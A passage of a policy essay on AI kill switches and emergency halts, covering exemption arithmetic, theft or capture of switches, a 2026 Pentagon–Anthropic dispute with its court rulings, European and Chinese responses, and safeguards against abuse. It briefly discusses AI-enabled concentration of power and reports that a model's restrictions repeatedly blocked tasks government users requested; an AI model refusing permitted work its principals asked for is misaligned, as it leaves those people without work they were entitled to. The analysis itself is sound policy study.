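A halt with an exemption could create this kind of exclusive access. Suppose a holder owns 5 per cent of the world's computing power and makes everyone else cut theirs by 99 per cent. The others' 95 per cent shrinks to 0.95 per cent of the original total, so the holder has 84 per cent of the computing power still running. If the holder had to make the same cut, its share would stay at 5 per cent. Buterin's rule that each signature must work for every covered device would prevent this, but an exemption for one country's armed forces would allow it again.

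Davidson and colleagues forecast the effects of AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025, and they do not say how many leaders would try to seize power. There is some milder evidence from June 2026. The partial relaxation of the June order had a defensible purpose, but for four days officials decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, one of the world's most capable models.

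The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warns that AI could become a scarce resource controlled by a handful of actors. The council also argues that talk of existential risk serves to justify locking down the most advanced models, which limits competition and open research. The June order is weak evidence for the second claim, because US officials justified it by citing the danger of hacking rather than extinction.

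### Capture or theft of the switch

Someone other than the intended holder might also gain control of a switch. Nvidia objects to kill switches largely because control of them could be stolen, and something similar has happened in a telephone network. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's network in Greece for lawful police use, and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. No comparable theft of an AI switch has come to light, but few such switches exist, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the risk is low.

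Insiders are harder to guard against than thieves. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies' security to hold even against their own senior executives, who could otherwise order staff to remove safeguards. A change of government can also give new officials control of a switch without anyone breaking the law. They may then use an old power for a purpose its creators never intended. Anthropic's supporters say the Pentagon did this in 2026.

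### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

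*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* quotes a statement in which Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply the Pentagon and also provide Anthropic's computing power, so this ban could have cut Anthropic off from its data centres. The formal designation only stopped the military and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems.

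The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier with a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the main memorandum, noted that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote kill switch. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon did have alternatives, since it had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, xAI and Google as well as Anthropic, according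 to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation against a government critic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage.

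On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It relied on a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that motives were irrelevant. It took no reassurance from the lack of a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Claude's restrictions had also repeatedly stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

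The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the law that Lin applied defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly than the one before the appeals court. The appeals court said it did not disagree with her reading of that law. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals majority found that it had acted over a contract term it considered essential.

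On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

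Anthropic was the more cautious party on these two uses of AI, and the government excluded it for refusing to give way. A government that controlled a chokepoint might likewise use it against a company that wanted to slow down. The majority's reasoning also creates a problem for halts in general, because the majority treats a developer's ability to deny its model's function as a supply-chain risk, whatever the developer's motives. That includes the ability to stop a model in an emergency, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep.

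Still, the Pentagon's complaint is reasonable for anyone subject to a private veto. Voters did not choose Anthropic to decide how the army fights, and the majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. The Pentagon was in a similar position to European governments that depend on American AI, and it responded as many of them want to, by looking for other suppliers.

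### Europe's response to the June order

European politicians reacted to the June order within days. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council said the kill switch was no longer hypothetical and called for more computing power, new European models and the recruitment of engineers from abroad. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the episode a further sign that Europe needed technological sovereignty.

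The EU's main proposal predates the shutdown, so it was not a response to it. On 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, the Commission published a package of measures that includes the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, published by the US think tank GMF, the act would grade cloud and AI systems on four levels of sovereignty and security. One aim is to prevent any supplier from having a "kill switch" for sensitive public services. GMF notes that President Trump will have left office before many of the provisions are due to take effect.

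According to Nolan, the package's target is €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years, and the Commission has not confirmed who will pay. That averages $49 billion a year across chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Just Security puts private investment in AI in the United States at $159 billion in 2025, and Chicago Policy Review puts it at nearly $286 billion. Under the proposed act, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have a strong European sovereignty standard, and any supplier could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

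European researchers disagree about whether Europe should build its own advanced AI or negotiate access to other developers' systems. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants joint investment like that behind Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could develop a rival to Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts, offering investment in data centres as an incentive and threatening trade measures. Röttger's doubts are supported by Geiping, who says that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

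Some public bodies have already changed suppliers. Nolan reports that the European Parliament replaced Google's search engine with the French Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved some public-sector systems away from Microsoft. But these changes concern search and office software, which are much easier to replace than a leading AI model, and they began before June 2026.

### China's response to a switch that did not exist

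China reacted to the mere prospect of a remote shutdown switch. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one. The Chip Security Act was then a two-month-old bill whose sponsors were asking for location checks, not remote shutdown.

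The regulator may have believed the allegation, or it may have wanted a reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Either way, the US debate about adding controls to chips gave China an argument against buying them, and China later restricted imports of the H20. Castro had predicted something similar in 2024. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, he argued that even close allies would resent the US being able to shut down their computers, and that lost sales would help foreign competitors.

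China made domestic chip production a national goal in 2015, long before this dispute. Farrell and Newman describe how an American ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, later made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Huawei's growing output therefore reflects a long-standing policy as well as the export controls, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

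### How fast dependants have built substitutes

These responses support the argument that each use of a chokepoint gives others more reason to build around it, because a substitute works like insurance and is worth more when the risk seems higher. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country €50 billion and its government puts the chance of one at 2 per cent. The government should then pay up to €1 billion for a substitute that would prevent the loss. If a cut-off elsewhere raises its estimate to 20 per cent, the substitute is worth €10 billion. Farrell and Newman likewise expect states to stay in a network until the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits.

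Paying for a substitute does not mean getting one soon, as the results so far show.

| Who depends on foreign supply | What they announced | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| EU, for chips | A rise from 10 to 20 per cent of world production by 2030 | On course for 11.7 per cent, as Kellerman reports |
| EU, for data centres | Three times the capacity in five to seven years | No measured effect yet |
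| International Criminal Court, for office software | A move from Microsoft to openDesk | A public plan within nine months of the US sanctions |
| China, for AI chips | Reliance on Chinese designs | Huawei's output should nearly double in 2026, to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's |

If that forecast holds, the EU will achieve about a sixth of the increase it wanted in chip production. The forecast predates the June order, and six months is too short to judge what the order has done to European supply. To meet its target of tripling data-centre capacity in five to seven years, the EU needs growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year, while the world's AI computing power has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. The two rates are not fully comparable, because newer chips do more work in the same building, but they suggest that Europe could meet its target and still depend on others.

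Customers can switch to another existing model in minutes, so they have less need to build anything. CEPA, a US think tank, wrote that Chinese competitors gained ground while Anthropic's models were off. The OpenRouter data offer little support for this, because the Chinese developer Z.ai gained most of its traffic after releasing a new model.

Substitutes at the hardware layers develop slowly, so they would hardly weaken a halt lasting a few weeks. A halt lasting several years would give China, in particular, time to build more of its own supply. China's reaction to the Chip Security Act shows that a chokepoint also starts to weaken before a halt begins. A government that uses a chokepoint in a minor dispute therefore loses some of the power that it, or a more cautious successor, would need in an emergency.

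### Safeguards against abuse

Shared control is the most direct safeguard against selfish use of a chokepoint. Requiring a second agency's consent for the Commerce Department's June order would have made abuse harder, but it would also have meant some delay and more missed halts. A second agency under the same president would still protect Americans from a rash official more than it would protect Europeans from the United States, so foreign governments would need a vote of their own.

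Legislators could also limit the reasons for a halt. Days before the June order, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model only over four specific risks and in light of an outside assessment. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, quotes the proposal and argues that Anthropic had directly asked for what happened. But the order followed no published assessment of that kind. Judges may also read the permitted reasons broadly, as the Pentagon case shows. Henderson argued that words such as "sabotage" limited the 2018 law to malicious acts, but her two colleagues did not read it that way.

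Automatic expiry would make a holder justify a halt repeatedly. Under the MIRI draft treaty, for example, emergency limits lapse after thirty days unless both countries agree to keep them. The Pentagon's designation has no expiry date. Expiry works badly against a lasting danger because opponents can wait for the halt to end. One remedy is to let a halt continue if the holder publishes fresh evidence and a larger group approves it.

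Court review has so far been too slow to correct a short halt. The June restrictions ended before any court ruled on them. In the Pentagon dispute, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It did not rule on the case until more than six months after Hegseth's determination. The majority excused the Pentagon for giving no advance notice because Anthropic had since had a chance to object. Judges can still end a long abuse, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make officials more careful, but neither helps a customer who has just lost an essential service.

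Public logs would be comparatively easy to keep. The US government did not publish the June letter, and outsiders could examine its legal grounds only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later. A log of every order, with its reasons and end date, would let researchers count how many halts proved unnecessary. Officials could delay publishing details that might help an attacker. A log would not stop someone who holds the power to halt AI systems and does not care about criticism.

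Just Security proposes a safeguard for countries that depend on others for AI, modelled on the International Energy Agency. Industrial countries founded the agency after the 1973 oil crisis and agreed to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies failed. A similar agreement on AI could guarantee members access to computing power and models. But the guarantee would weaken a halt, because a member could demand service from the others while a cautious one was trying to stop it. The agreement would need an exception for emergencies, and its members would have to decide who could declare an emergency.

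None of these safeguards makes a switch harmless, but having no switch also carries a political risk. Davidson and colleagues expect AI development to concentrate power on its own. The cost of building leading models is rising, so fewer companies can compete. Once AI does most AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and its executives or a government could keep the best systems for themselves. On this view, a halt that binds everyone, including the leader, could limit that concentration of power.

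That argument supports a switch only if the leader does not control it. Davidson and colleagues accept a single central AI project only where it is necessary to reduce other risks, and the same caution seems right for a single central switch. They prefer several suppliers, shared access to AI and rules that no one person can remove. They consider terms of service hard to remove when a developer builds them into its technology. Anthropic's limits on military use were an early example, and the appeals court has let the Pentagon exclude the company for insisting on them. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.
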